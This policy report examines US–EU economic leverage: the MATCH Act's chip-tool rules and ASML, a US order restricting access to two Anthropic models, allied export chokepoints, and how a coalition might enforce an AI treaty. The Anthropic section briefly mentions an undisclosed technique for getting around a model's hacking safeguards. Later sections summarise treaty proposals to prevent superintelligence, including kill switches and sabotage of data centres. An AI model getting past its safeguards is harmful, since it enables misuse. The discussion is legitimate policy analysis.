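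The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, has said that allies should agree on export controls through consultation, according to *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* (葉, 2026). When EU officials complained about the MATCH Act, the White House replied that Congress was behind the bill. That reply leaves some hope of weak enforcement, but it also means that lobbying the administration may not be enough. The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, therefore announced a direct appeal to Congress, according to *Dutch minister rushes to Washington to stop US MATCH Act chip restrictions* (The Hague Insider, 2026).

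Dutch trade minister Sjoerdsma was due to fly to Washington in the week of 7 December for two days of lobbying against the Match Act. He said the Netherlands "cannot accept this law coming into effect" (Darroch, 2026, *Trade minister Sjoerdsma to fly to US to lobby against Match Act*). Support for the bill had grown by then, partly because of allegations of Chinese spying that involved Nvidia.

China provided about a third of ASML's €32.7 billion revenue in 2025, and the company expects that share to fall to about 20% in 2026. Its finance chief, Roger Dassen, estimated that a full ban on servicing in China could cut revenue by 14 to 15%, or roughly €4.6 billion to €4.9 billion at the 2025 level. JP Morgan has already lowered its forecast of ASML's 2028 revenue by 10%.

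### The order on Anthropic's models

The second case involved an American product. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered the AI company Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its two strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which were versions of the same underlying model. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public with safeguards that limited its use for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer restrictions and was available only to selected organisations.

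The department relied on its national security powers over exports. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known use of export controls against a specific leading AI model. US export law also treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export (a "deemed export"). The order therefore covered a French engineer in California as well as one in Paris, and it included Anthropic's foreign employees.

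Anthropic could not check the nationality of everyone who used the models through shared cloud services, so it shut them down for all customers. This was overcompliance, because the order still allowed US citizens to use the models. Anthropic's less powerful models stayed available.

Officials told Anthropic that they had acted after learning of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, according to *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn 2026). The company replied that the technique was narrow and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could produce similar results. A demonstration it reviewed had found only a few minor, already known software flaws, according to CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order*. Some critics suspected that the administration was punishing Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for every lawful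 purpose. Others pointed out that the company had described Mythos as too dangerous for general release. The government's letter gave no details of its concern, so outsiders could not judge how serious the risk was.

Allies received no special treatment. Britain asked the White House for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). Days before the order, Anthropic was discussing access to Mythos with ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. After it, the EU had to open talks with the White House, because Anthropic could not restore access without US permission.

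Washington lifted the restrictions after nearly three weeks, which Casteels attributes to negotiations with Anthropic. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had met President Trump at the G7 summit in France, and Trump later said he no longer considered the company a threat to national security. The EU's talks may have helped, but there is no public evidence that they did. Some American customers also wanted the models back, so Washington had domestic reasons to end the shutdown even without a European threat.

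### Could the EU's instruments have helped?

The Blocking Statute would have been useless against the June order, because the company that had to obey was American and controlled the models. The EU would also have had a weak legal complaint, because it accepts that a state may regulate its own companies, and the order restricted what an American company supplied.

The Anti-Coercion Instrument would not have worked much better. Washington had not asked the EU or a member state to do anything in return for access. The EU would have had a case if, for example, the United States had offered to restore the models once Europe dropped a digital law. The outage also ended long before the EU could have finished even the 15-week procedure in the earlier hypothetical schedule. French leaders instead called for faster support for the French AI company Mistral. A strong European model would have made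 the cutoff less harmful, whatever Washington's motive.

The MATCH Act is different because it would penalise a European company for exports that its own government allows. The Commission could add the Act to the Blocking Statute's annex, which would forbid ASML to comply, but the statute cannot make an American supplier deliver parts. ASML would probably ask for permission to obey US law, as Clearstream did, and the Commission could hardly refuse without endangering Europe's most valuable company. If the Netherlands adopted matching controls, Dutch law would ban the exports and the statute could no longer protect them.

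The Anti-Coercion Instrument fits the MATCH Act much better. Liesje Schreinemacher, the Dutch trade minister in 2023, said the instrument did not apply to the US rules on ASML because they were not directed at the Netherlands, and parliament defeated a motion from Volt to invoke it. The analyst Frans-Paul van der Putten answered in Innovation Origins that the United States was taking a decision that belonged to the Dutch government. Schreinemacher's argument would be hard to make about the MATCH Act, because Congress would set allied governments a deadline to adopt specific controls, threaten their exporters if the governments refused, and offer relief if they gave in. That comes close to the EU's definition of coercion.

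Washington would still have a defence, because many Europeans also want to keep advanced chips from China's armed forces, and the Act requires US officials to try diplomacy first.

Under this timetable, the EU has an opportunity it lacked over Greenland. If the Commission opened an examination in early January 2027 and governments moved quickly, the EU could have measures ready by late April, before the earliest deadline in the table. It could set them to take effect on the day Washington extended its rules to ASML. But on the slow schedule, the measures would not apply until the summer of 2028.

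The response would also be modest. If the Commission counted only the servicing revenue that ASML stood to lose, the injury would roughly equal what a 5% duty on the 2025 list of €93 billion in US goods would raise. A response of that size could still worry some American exporters, but members of Congress who see chip tools as a national security issue would probably accept it.

The Dutch would also need the votes of other member states. In 2023 Tobias Gehrke of the European Council on Foreign Relations told Innovation Origins that the restrictions on ASML were a big story in the Netherlands but not elsewhere, and that France wanted exports to remain a national matter. He did not expect the EU to use the instrument against an ally as important as the United States. France and Germany have supported the Dutch against the bill, which suggests that this has begun to change, but lobbying Congress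 together is much easier than voting to penalize the United States.

### ASML as leverage

Some Europeans think the EU already has a stronger threat than tariffs. Niclas Poitiers and Tillman Schenk of the Brussels think tank Bruegel argue that Europe has leverage because Washington needs Dutch cooperation to keep advanced lithography out of China. Casteels, who disagrees, summarises their view as sovereignty through indispensability. Van der Lugt makes a similar case and would use ASML to bargain for the chip technology that Europe lacks.

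The history of the Dutch restrictions gives this argument some support. The United States spent years lobbying the Dutch government, which it would not have needed to do if it could easily have controlled ASML alone. American companies such as Nvidia, Apple and AMD also depend on ASML, because manufacturers could not produce their processors without its machines. An interruption would soon damage the US lead in AI.

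Casteels replies that it is a mistake to equate Europe with the Netherlands. Under EU law each member state controls its own sensitive exports, and Washington prefers to deal with governments one at a time. Van der Lugt thinks this stopped being a purely national question in October 2023, when the United States overrode a Dutch decision, which created a trade dispute for the EU to handle. The Anti-Coercion Instrument partly supports her view, since it allows the EU to restrict exports. But the Netherlands would bear much of the cost of restricting ASML's exports, and other governments would be reluctant to force that cost on the Dutch.

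American parts are a bigger obstacle because they give Washington something close to a veto. But stopping all light sources from leaving San Diego would halt production of machines that American chip companies need, so a total cutoff is not very credible. Washington could do less damage by supplying ASML on condition that the parts do not go into machines for China, which the House text explicitly allows. The Netherlands has no equally precise way to retaliate. It could refuse machines for factories in the United States, but most leading chips come from Taiwan, and withholding machines there would hurt a partner that had done nothing wrong.

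ASML would also suffer from its own government's threat to ban its exports, because less than 1% of its revenue came from Europe in 2025 and nearly all its sales are in Asia and the United States. An export ban would concentrate the cost of a dispute on ASML, whereas a tariff spreads it over many companies.

Finally, a cutoff would encourage customers to find substitutes. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, and Dassen warn that tighter US controls would push China to develop rival machines faster. They have a commercial interest in saying so, but the same reasoning applies to a European ban on sales to the United States. Washington could pay American or Japanese companies to develop alternatives, and ASML's San Diego division already has some of the necessary expertise. Developing a rival EUV machine would probably take many years, so this is a weak objection to a short ban but a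 stronger one to a threat that Europe wants to keep using.

Withholding service would work faster than withholding new machines. If the estimate for Chinese factories also applies to American ones, they would begin to lose output within 12 to 18 months. Washington could retaliate many times before then, and the Dutch government has not publicly threatened either step. ASML gives Washington a reason to listen to the Dutch government, and has perhaps given the Dutch some influence over details, such as the US controls on etching tools. So far, the Netherlands has not been able to use ASML to refuse a restriction that Washington was determined to get.

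## What a coalition could withhold from the United States, and what it would risk

The Netherlands cannot easily use ASML against Washington because ASML's machines need American parts. Other allied exports depend less on American suppliers. In February 2026, weeks after the Greenland crisis, the German think tank Dezernat Zukunft argued that Europe could use some of these exports, along with its market and financial rules, to make US pressure expensive.

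### Economic size and leverage

*Europe's Trump Cards* (Sigl-Glöckner, Inan and colleagues, 2026) defines leverage as the ability to impose costs on another country without suffering comparable harm. The United States has a far larger GDP than even the ten largest European economies combined, but a government can use its economy as a threat only by threatening to close its market or to withhold something the other side needs.

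Withholding a product works best if the buyer cannot replace it quickly and the seller can make it without the buyer's help. When a supply chain crosses rival countries, a dispute between them can disrupt production. In October 2025 the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands. Beijing restricted exports within days, and Honda expected to make 110,000 fewer vehicles.

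The Elcano Royal Institute's *Relearning the language of power* counts 67 products for which Europe supplies more than 80% of US imports, including insulin and machines for making paper and textiles. This count probably overstates Europe's leverage, because Americans may also make these products at home. The Jacques Delors Institute's *Relearning the Language of Power* (2026), the longer report behind the count, recommends combining threats to withhold exports with offers of cooperation, so that other middle powers would want to join Europe.

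The table gives rough timings for the main options, assuming that the governments concerned have already agreed to act.

| What allies could restrict | Who would decide | When it would hurt | When substitutes would appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium-sized gas turbines | EU, by qualified majority | Months if the EU overrides signed contracts, otherwise years | 2 to 5 years |
| Enriched uranium | Britain, France, Germany and the Netherlands | After 18 months or more | 5 to 10 years |
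| Advanced memory chips | South Korea | Weeks | 2 to 4 years |
| Chip-coating machines and chemicals | Japan | Months | 1 year for some chemicals, longer for machines |
| US services and intellectual property | EU, by qualified majority, or unanimously for a tax | Days for share prices, months for revenue | US companies have no comparable market to move to |
| Purchases of US securities | EU and British regulators | Immediately | Days to months, as other buyers step in |

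### Gas turbines for data centres

US data centres need electricity sooner than the grid can provide it, so their operators are buying gas turbines to generate their own. GE Vernova of the United States, Siemens Energy of Germany and Mitsubishi Power of Japan supply two-thirds of the turbines for gas plants under construction, and some buyers wait as long as seven years. Siemens Energy dominates the market for turbines of 40 to 60 megawatts, which data centres use for on-site power. In early 2026 it could deliver them in 12 to 36 months. It builds the main model in Finspång, Sweden, with key parts from Britain.

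Sigl-Glöckner and colleagues estimate that if the EU made Siemens Energy serve European customers first, the delays could cost large US cloud companies as much as €50 billion. Siemens Energy would lose no revenue if Europeans bought every turbine it diverted, and at most €7 billion if nobody did. In that worst case for Europe, US losses could be about seven times as large as European losses.

This ratio already allows for the possibility that nobody else buys the turbines. But it assumes, in Europe's favour, that data centres cannot find other power in time and that Washington does not retaliate. The first row below uses the paper's figures, and the others change the assumptions.

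| Case | US loss | European loss | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody buys the diverted turbines | €50 billion | €7 billion | 7.1 |
| Other customers buy half of them | €50 billion | €3.5 billion | 14.3 |
| Nobody buys them, but US data centres avoid half the delay costs | €25 billion | €7 billion | 3.6 |
| The same, and US retaliation costs Europe €20 billion | €25 billion | €27 billion | 0.9 |

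The main risk is US retaliation. The EU sold the United States more than €500 billion of goods in 2024, so an extra 10% tariff on those goods would come to over €50 billion a year if trade stayed the same. American buyers would pay part of that, but it could still cancel most of Europe's advantage.

The €50 billion figure is also the least certain, because the paper does not show how it was calculated. The €7 billion figure probably overstates the damage to Siemens Energy, because it is revenue and the company would save some production costs.

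News since February suggests that other customers would take many of the turbines. Siemens Energy booked 15 gigawatts of new orders in one quarter, and customers were waiting three years or more (Penrod, 2026, *Siemens’ gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing*). The company expects demand from many industries and thinks it could stay high through 2035 (Penrod, 2026, *Elevated demand for gas turbines could persist through 2035*). But because the queue is so long, a rule covering only new orders might not hurt anyone for three years. To act faster, the EU would have to override signed contracts.

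American customers could also get around a narrow ban by using smaller turbines. In September 2026 Siemens Energy agreed to supply 119 of these for mobile power plants in the United States, some for data centres, according to the companies' announcement, *Dynamis Power Solutions and Siemens Energy Support Growing U.S. Power Demand* (2026). They average about 14 megawatts, so a data centre could combine several instead of buying one medium-sized turbine. The EU could extend the ban to smaller turbines and to the parts GE Vernova makes in France and Hungary, but each extension would give manufacturers another reason to move production to the United States, where Siemens Energy is already investing $1 billion in turbines and grid equipment.

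The EU can order companies to put European customers first only after declaring a supply crisis, whereas US law already allows priority orders for domestic energy projects. The Anti-Coercion Instrument permits export restrictions, but only after a long procedure.

### Enriched uranium

European companies provide about 80% of US imports of low-enriched uranium, the fuel for most nuclear reactors. The main suppliers are Orano, which the French state controls, and Urenco, which Britain, Germany and the Netherlands jointly oversee. Britain, which has left the EU, would therefore have to join any serious restriction.

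Reactors need new fuel only every 18 to 24 months, and their owners keep stocks, so a cutoff would not cause blackouts soon. Sigl-Glöckner and colleagues think the threat would mainly deter investors. The Trump administration wants ten large reactors under construction by 2030 and four times today's nuclear capacity by 2050, but few companies would finance a reactor that has to run for decades if they doubted its fuel supply.

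The 80% figure covers only imports. Urenco also enriches uranium at a plant in New Mexico, which European governments could hardly shut down against Washington's will. The United States could also buy from Russia. Congress banned Russian enriched uranium in 2024 but allowed waivers until 2028, and imports appear to have continued. A European restriction would give Washington a reason to prolong this trade, which Europe wants to end.

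### Memory chips and chip tools from South Korea and Japan

South Korea could hurt the US AI industry faster than Europe could. AI processors need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung make most of it, and the only other large producer is Micron, a US company. Micron could not replace their output quickly, because a new memory factory takes years to build.

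A simple ban on exports to the United States would miss most of this memory, since manufacturers ship it to Taiwan, where TSMC packages it with processors for Nvidia and others. South Korea would have to control where the finished processors went, as the United States does with its Foreign Direct Product Rule. The threat to withhold this memory is one of the strongest available to any ally, but South Korea has unusually strong reasons not to make it. It would risk its largest export industry, because SK Hynix and Samsung use American chip-making tools and both have factories in China that need US permission to import more of them. South Korea also relies on US troops and nuclear weapons to deter North Korea.

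Japan's Tokyo Electron leads the market for machines that coat silicon wafers with light-sensitive chemicals, and Japanese companies make most of the chemicals. A ban on machine exports to the United States would affect new chip factories first, while a ban on the chemicals would cause shortages at existing factories within months because the chemicals cannot be stored for long.

In July 2019, during a dispute over wartime labour, Japan tightened controls on exports to South Korea of three chemicals used to make chips and displays. Korean companies drew on stocks, bought from other countries and developed their own suppliers, and chip production continued without serious interruption. The controls raised Korean companies' costs but also encouraged customers to stop depending on Japan. Japan had eased all the controls by 2023.

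### Taxing exports instead of stopping them

Allies could apply pressure more gradually with an export tax than with an export ban. The economist Daniel Gros estimates in *Europe's Best Tools for Countering Trump* (2026) that the United States buys $300 billion a year of goods for which the EU is its dominant supplier. He would tax only the goods that Washington has exempted from its own tariffs, since the exemptions suggest that it fears higher prices. A 10% tax on the full $300 billion would cost American buyers $30 billion a year if they kept buying the same amount and paid the whole tax.

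In practice they would buy less, and European exporters would absorb some of the tax. The list would also shrink if the EU left out medicines, which are among Gros's main examples. Sigl-Glöckner and colleagues reject using specialised blood products as leverage, both on ethical grounds and because Washington could retaliate against European drugs. Still, unlike a ban, an export tax would let European factories keep most of their orders and raise money that governments could use for compensation.

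### The European market and US technology companies

EU households spend about $10 trillion a year, half as much as American households but more than Chinese ones. Meta earns 23% of its revenue in Europe. Sigl-Glöckner and colleagues estimate that if Apple, Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and Tesla earned the same share there, the seven companies' European revenue would total more than $500 billion a year. They offer this only as an order of magnitude. It is probably too high for the EU alone, because Meta's European figure includes Britain and other countries outside the EU.

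Investors could react more strongly than these sales suggest, because they have bought the companies' shares at prices that depend on continued growth. If the seven companies' share prices fell to the normal historical ratio of price to profits for large US companies, they would lose about 30% of their value. An American with $100,000 in a retirement account, a quarter of it in these companies, would lose about $7,500, and losses like that would worry many more voters than a tariff on motorcycles would.

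A more cautious estimate counts only services sold from the United States to the EU. They came to $295 billion in 2024, or 0.9% of US GDP, according to economists at Pantheon Macroeconomics whom Edwards (2026) cites in *7 ways Europe could hurt the U.S. economically*. The economists think restricting services could hurt the United States much more than tariffs on goods could, but it would also hurt Europe more. Amazon, Google and Microsoft provide about 70% of Europe's cloud computing, so European companies could not do without them for long.

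Narrower measures would leave the services running. EU fines have not changed US policy, as Sigl-Glöckner and colleagues admit. Recent fines, such as €500 million for Apple, were small for such large companies. Gros would tax the roughly €100 billion in royalties that flows to the United States each year, mostly from technology companies' Irish subsidiaries. A 10% tax would raise about €10 billion a year. But EU taxes need the support of every member government, and Ireland would probably refuse. Under the Anti-Coercion Instrument, a qualified majority could restrict the use of American intellectual property without Ireland's vote.

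Gros thinks Washington would have few ways to retaliate against a royalty tax. That looks too optimistic because in June 2026 Trump threatened a 100% tariff on EU countries planning digital taxes.

### Why a sale of US securities is hard to order

The United States needs foreigners to keep buying its government bonds, known as Treasuries. It borrows about $1.8 trillion a year to cover its budget deficit, and European investors hold roughly $3 trillion of Treasuries. Deutsche Bank put total European holdings of US bonds and shares at $8 trillion, almost twice as much as the rest of the world combined.

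European governments own little of the US assets held in Europe. Most belong to private banks, insurers, pension funds and their customers, and the managers have a duty to look after savers' money. If a mass sale raised US interest rates by one percentage point, a fund with a typical $10 billion holding of Treasuries might lose about 6% of its value, or $600 million. Every manager would want to sell before the others did, or not at all. A government would need a new law to force them to sell, and it might then have to compensate savers.

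Voluntary sales have been tiny. The Danish pension fund AkademikerPension announced on 20 January 2026 that it would sell $100 million of Treasuries, according to *How Could Europe Respond to Future U.S. Threats to Greenland?* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. That was about 0.003% of European holdings. CSIS adds that a large sale would work better if European governments issued many more euro bonds at the same time, since sellers need somewhere else to put their money.

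Regulators could more easily make Treasuries less attractive to hold. Gros proposes gradually ending the rule that lets banks in Europe treat them as risk-free. Sigl-Glöckner and colleagues would instead ease the rules for European government bonds. They would also make it more expensive to borrow against Treasuries for hedge funds, which have become major buyers. Much of this borrowing takes place in London, so Britain would have to cooperate.

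By one estimate, a rise of 0.2 percentage points in US interest rates would cost Washington over $60 billion a year. This seems to apply the higher rate to the entire debt of about $30 trillion, but the government would pay it only on new borrowing and on old bonds as they came due and were refinanced. If a third of the debt came due in the first year, that year's cost would be at most about $24 billion. Market turmoil could still alarm Washington well before those costs built up, as it did in April 2025. But investors might also sell European shares and bonds in a panic, and no regulator could control how far prices fell. Trump has also promised "big retaliation" against any European country that sells Treasuries.

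### What Washington could do in return

The president could act faster than any coalition. OFAC can put a European company on its sanctions list in a day, and the company's banks would probably drop it before any turbine ban took effect. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, could also refuse to lend dollars to foreign central banks in a crisis. In March 2020 it opened or expanded dollar credit lines with 14 of them. But European banks that could not borrow dollars would have to raise them by selling Treasuries, which would push up US interest rates. Washington can therefore punish a few European companies with little harm to itself, but cutting off Europe's whole financial system would badly damage the US financial system.

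Cloud services pose a similar problem. CSIS's *The Transatlantic Tech Clash* (2025) cites claims that cloud services would keep running for at least six months after a US cut-off order. Microsoft has promised to fight any such order in court and to keep backup data in Switzerland. Even so, few European companies could move all their systems in six months. The June order on Anthropic's models showed that access to AI can stop much faster. Besch and Varma (2026), in *Will American Power in Europe Run Out?*, consider technology the United States' greatest source of power over Europe. They add that if the United States used this power, Europeans would rush to replace American companies, which would lose their largest foreign market.

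Gas is a more immediate worry. The United States supplies 58% of Europe's liquefied natural gas. Sigl-Glöckner and colleagues expected a world surplus from 2027 that would give buyers more bargaining power, and thought Europe could eventually replace most American gas. Their forecast predates the US and Israeli war on Iran, which disrupted other supplies. They also point out that limiting exports could lower energy prices for Americans, and so might be popular. US law protects existing export permits, which makes a sudden cut-off difficult, but Washington can delay permits for new terminals.

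Europe has the least leverage in defence. About 70,000 US soldiers are stationed there, and European armies rely on the United States for intelligence, missile defence and the nuclear deterrent. Washington can also refuse licences for the American technology in European weapons. European companies make parts for the American F-35 fighter, but CSIS judges that the United States has far more leverage. Washington would lose bases that it used in its 2026 war on Iran if it withdrew completely, so smaller American threats, such as delaying missiles or reducing aid to Ukraine, are more believable. Researchers at the Berlin institute SWP expect Europe to need five to ten years of much greater effort to reduce its dependence on the United States.

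Washington could aim these threats at individual governments. Sweden builds Siemens Energy's medium-sized turbines and the Gripen fighter, which contains a lot of US-controlled technology. If the EU restricted the turbines, Washington could withhold Gripen licences until Sweden argued for lifting the restrictions. It could also offer Poland more US troops for opposing the measures, and promise Ireland to leave its drug exports alone. Clingendael's *Coercive Extractivism* (2026) describes how the current administration uses Europe's economic and military dependence to extract concessions, and lists political division among the reasons Europe is vulnerable.

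### Optimists and sceptics

The optimists do not claim that Europe could win an all-out economic war. Sigl-Glöckner and colleagues propose slow, selective pressure, and Gros warns against copying China, which retaliated against US tariffs in 2025 until both countries' rates passed 100%. Edwards reports that Joachim Klement of the investment bank Panmure Liberum expects Trump to escalate at first, then retreat within a few weeks if the other side stays firm. Bosticco (2026) argues in *Why the United States Needs Europe* that, to outcompete China, the United States needs Europe to help produce its technology as well as buy it.

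Sceptics accept that these dependencies exist but doubt governments can use them. *The Limits of Leverage*, by guywj, argues that a company that loses a major customer also loses the money and technical feedback that keep it ahead. The company's customers look for substitutes, and Western governments have little practice in directing private companies for foreign-policy ends. The comparison with a bee sting, which works only once, fits ASML and the turbines well, but it fits a tax or a financial rule less well because regulators can adjust those and use them again.

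The EU is also vulnerable. Ülgen (2026) finds in *From Trade Dependence to Geopolitical Leverage* that the EU imports a group of goods at growing risk, as their suppliers become more concentrated and harder to replace. The political scientist Henry Farrell warns in *The chokepoint view has a massive blind spot* (2026) that when every country builds up its ability to cut others off, each feels less safe and builds up further. A turbine ban could lead Washington to restrict something else just to prepare for the next dispute.

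Europe's success over Greenland is limited evidence for the optimists. Besch and Varma acknowledge the objection that European pressure may have worked partly because most Americans didn't want the island anyway. A demand with strong support in Congress, such as tighter controls on chip exports to China, would be a harder test. Even if the United States lost more than the coalition did, it might not give way. The full €50 billion from the turbine example is only about 0.2% of US GDP, so it would matter mainly through the political influence of the technology companies that lost it.

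### Compensating those who bear the cost

The EU's planned solidarity mechanism is meant for member states hit by foreign coercion or retaliation. Sigl-Glöckner and colleagues propose compensating companies as well. A €7 billion loss would be serious for Siemens Energy, whose capital spending in 2025 was €1.7 billion, but it comes to only about €15 per person across the EU.

Compensating the company for lost profit rather than lost revenue would be cheaper and fairer, since it could still sell some of the turbines elsewhere. Long-term losses would be harder to measure, since it might be unclear whether an American customer that chose GE Vernova five years later did so because of the ban or the price. Governments could also require compensated companies to keep production in Europe, in line with the authors' view that public support should come with such commitments.

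For countries, they recommend negotiating packages before a crisis, so that each government gains something and gives something up. Sweden might receive help for turbine workers, and Ireland might receive money for lost investment. Germany's partners have outvoted it on tariffs against Chinese electric cars, but the authors consider it harder to choose which of a partner's industries to hurt than to defend Europe's own industries against imports.

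Export taxes could finance part of this. A 10% tax on all of Gros's $300 billion in exports would raise up to $30 billion a year, several times what Siemens Energy could lose. That would fall far short of covering the combined losses from a broad US tariff, a loss of cloud services and weaker defence. An EU fund also would not automatically help South Korea, Japan or Britain, whose governments would need their own guarantees before risking a dispute with Washington.

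## Whether a coalition could penalize the United States for breaking an AI agreement

As of early December 2026, no known treaty requires the United States to limit how powerful an AI system it builds, and none of its known AI agreements provides for penalties. A coalition that wanted to punish a breach would first need an agreement that the United States could break.

### What the United States has agreed to

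The closest thing to a treaty is the Council of Europe's convention on AI, which is meant to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The United States was among the first signatories in 2024 (Irish Tech News). Canada and Japan signed in February 2025 (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*), and the EU ratified it on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). There is no public sign that the United States has ratified it, and a state that has only signed a treaty just has to avoid defeating its purpose. The convention takes effect only after five ratifications, three of them by Council of Europe members (*Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*). Even a full party would face no trade penalties, because the convention leaves disputes to negotiation and does not require states to apply it to national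 security.

Washington's agreements with China are looser. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). They also planned a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" to meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). But the summit produced no binding AI agreement, and Trump said he would leave AI regulation "exactly where it is" (Mills, *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*, 2026).

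The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI. They discussed superintelligence without defining it, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how that would work.

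Two other documents are voluntary or preparatory. In September Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a safety accord that he called "morally binding", according to MercoPress' *Trump and six tech companies sign a voluntary artificial intelligence safety accord* (2026). In November the United States and nine partners in Pax Silica, the US-led supply-chain group, signed a declaration that sets up five working groups but imposes no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security*.

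### What the law would allow after a breach

If the United States ratified a treaty limiting AI training and then committed a material breach, the other parties could agree unanimously to suspend or end the treaty. A breach is material if a state repudiates the treaty or violates a provision essential to its purpose. One party could also suspend its own obligations if the breach radically changed every party's position, as it might under a disarmament treaty. The United States never ratified the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which contains these rules, but it accepts many of them as customary law.

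Suspending an AI treaty would be a strange penalty for breaking it, because it would free the other parties to build the systems they had wanted to prevent. China might use that freedom, but Canada or Belgium could do little with it.

Governments that penalized the United States outside the treaty, for instance by raising tariffs above WTO limits, would have to justify it under the law of countermeasures. They would have to call on the United States to comply, keep their response proportionate and stop once the breach ended. In 2001 the UN's International Law Commission published rules on state responsibility, which are not binding but which courts often cite. Under those rules, every party to a treaty counts as injured if one state's breach radically changes the position of all the others. A ban on superintelligence would probably qualify, since one state's breach could make the other parties'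 restraint pointless.

Governments outside the treaty would have a weaker claim. If only the United States and China had signed, the EU could not easily say that a US breach had injured it. The Commission left open whether uninjured states may take countermeasures in the common interest. Western governments have since frozen the Russian central bank's reserves over the invasion of Ukraine, which supports such a right, but most countries have not joined them. If the United States lawfully withdrew, building the system after the notice period ended would not breach the treaty and so could not justify countermeasures.

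The UN Security Council could order sanctions, but the United States could veto them, because the UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain only from certain votes on peaceful settlement. An AI treaty could get around the veto with a snapback procedure like the one for Iran, but the United States would have to accept the procedure in advance, knowing that it might become the target.

WTO rules are a smaller obstacle. They let a government restrict trade when it considers this necessary to protect its essential security during a war or other "emergency in international relations". WTO panels have ruled since 2019 that they can review such claims, and in 2022 they rejected the US security defence of its steel tariffs. The US government still insists that each government judges its own security needs, so it would struggle to object in principle if coalition members judged theirs.

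### Why the Anti-Coercion Instrument would come second

The EU could not use its Anti-Coercion Instrument to punish the breach itself, because a government that trains a forbidden AI model is not trying to force a decision on Europe, however dangerous the model is.

The EU could use the instrument in response to US retaliation. If the EU excluded an American AI developer from its market and Trump threatened a 25% tariff lasting until it reversed the decision, he would be using trade to change one specific European act. A threat to punish Denmark for staying in the treaty would qualify equally well. The EU would still have to complete the instrument's procedure, which took at least 15 weeks in the earlier hypothetical schedules.

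The first penalty would therefore need another legal basis. Foreign-policy sanctions would need every EU government's consent. The EU could pass a special trade law by qualified majority, but the law would be of little use unless it passed before the crisis.

### A treaty led by the United States and China

The most detailed draft of an AI treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that considers superintelligence a threat to human survival. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) defines superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The treaty would halt progress towards such AI, possibly for decades, until researchers know how to build it safely.

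The draft bans training runs that use more than 10<sup>24</sup> calculations, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Countries would also have to restrict research that could lead to superintelligence. They would have to move into declared facilities any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

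An Executive Council would govern the agreement, and its first members would be the United States and China. The Council could find that a party had broken the rules, make that party give up AI hardware and call for sanctions. But it acts only by consensus, and the draft does not require an accused member to abstain. The United States could therefore block a finding against itself, and even a surprise inspection of its data centres.

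The main threat is another article, which lets any party with credible evidence act without the Council's approval. That party would normally begin with trade restrictions, asset freezes or visa bans. As a last resort, it could sabotage computers, seize chips or bomb a data centre. The other parties promise not to retaliate, and the Council reviews the action afterwards. This procedure avoids the American veto, but a government prepared to break the central ban would be unlikely to keep its promise not to retaliate.

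A party may withdraw with 12 months' notice. During that year it must hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips, and it remains a possible target after it leaves. Scher and colleagues admit barriers to withdrawal are hard to enforce. North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the sanctions that followed did not stop its weapons programme. Scher and colleagues suggest that the United States and China could install kill switches in each other's clusters that could permanently shut down the chips.

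If the United States left, China would have to fund the Council's regular budget alone and would be its only member unless the two had admitted others. European governments that wanted to enforce the treaty would have to join a Chinese-led campaign against the country whose troops and nuclear weapons protect them. Few would do this unless they feared superintelligence more than losing that protection.

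MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) argues that rivals can cooperate against a grave enough danger, as Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union did against Nazi Germany. But that alliance fought an outside enemy. If the United States broke an AI agreement, the danger would come from one of the allies. The essay also argues that deterrence is unlikely to stop powerful people who believe they can win the race. It concludes that the coalition must make superintelligence impossible to build.

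MIRI proposes to penalize countries outside the agreement mainly by denying them advanced chips, because so few companies can make them. This would work much less well against the United States than against almost any other country. American companies design most AI chips, and the United States would leave the treaty with a huge stock of chips unless it had obeyed the rules on giving them up. Those chips would wear out and become obsolete, but a government in a hurry might need them for only a year or two.

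### A coalition of middle powers

Conjecture and ControlAI, two AI safety organisations, have proposed an agreement that could start without the United States or China. Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to countries outside the agreement, and imports of AI services from them. Members would also decide in advance which kinds of AI research would trigger heavier penalties.

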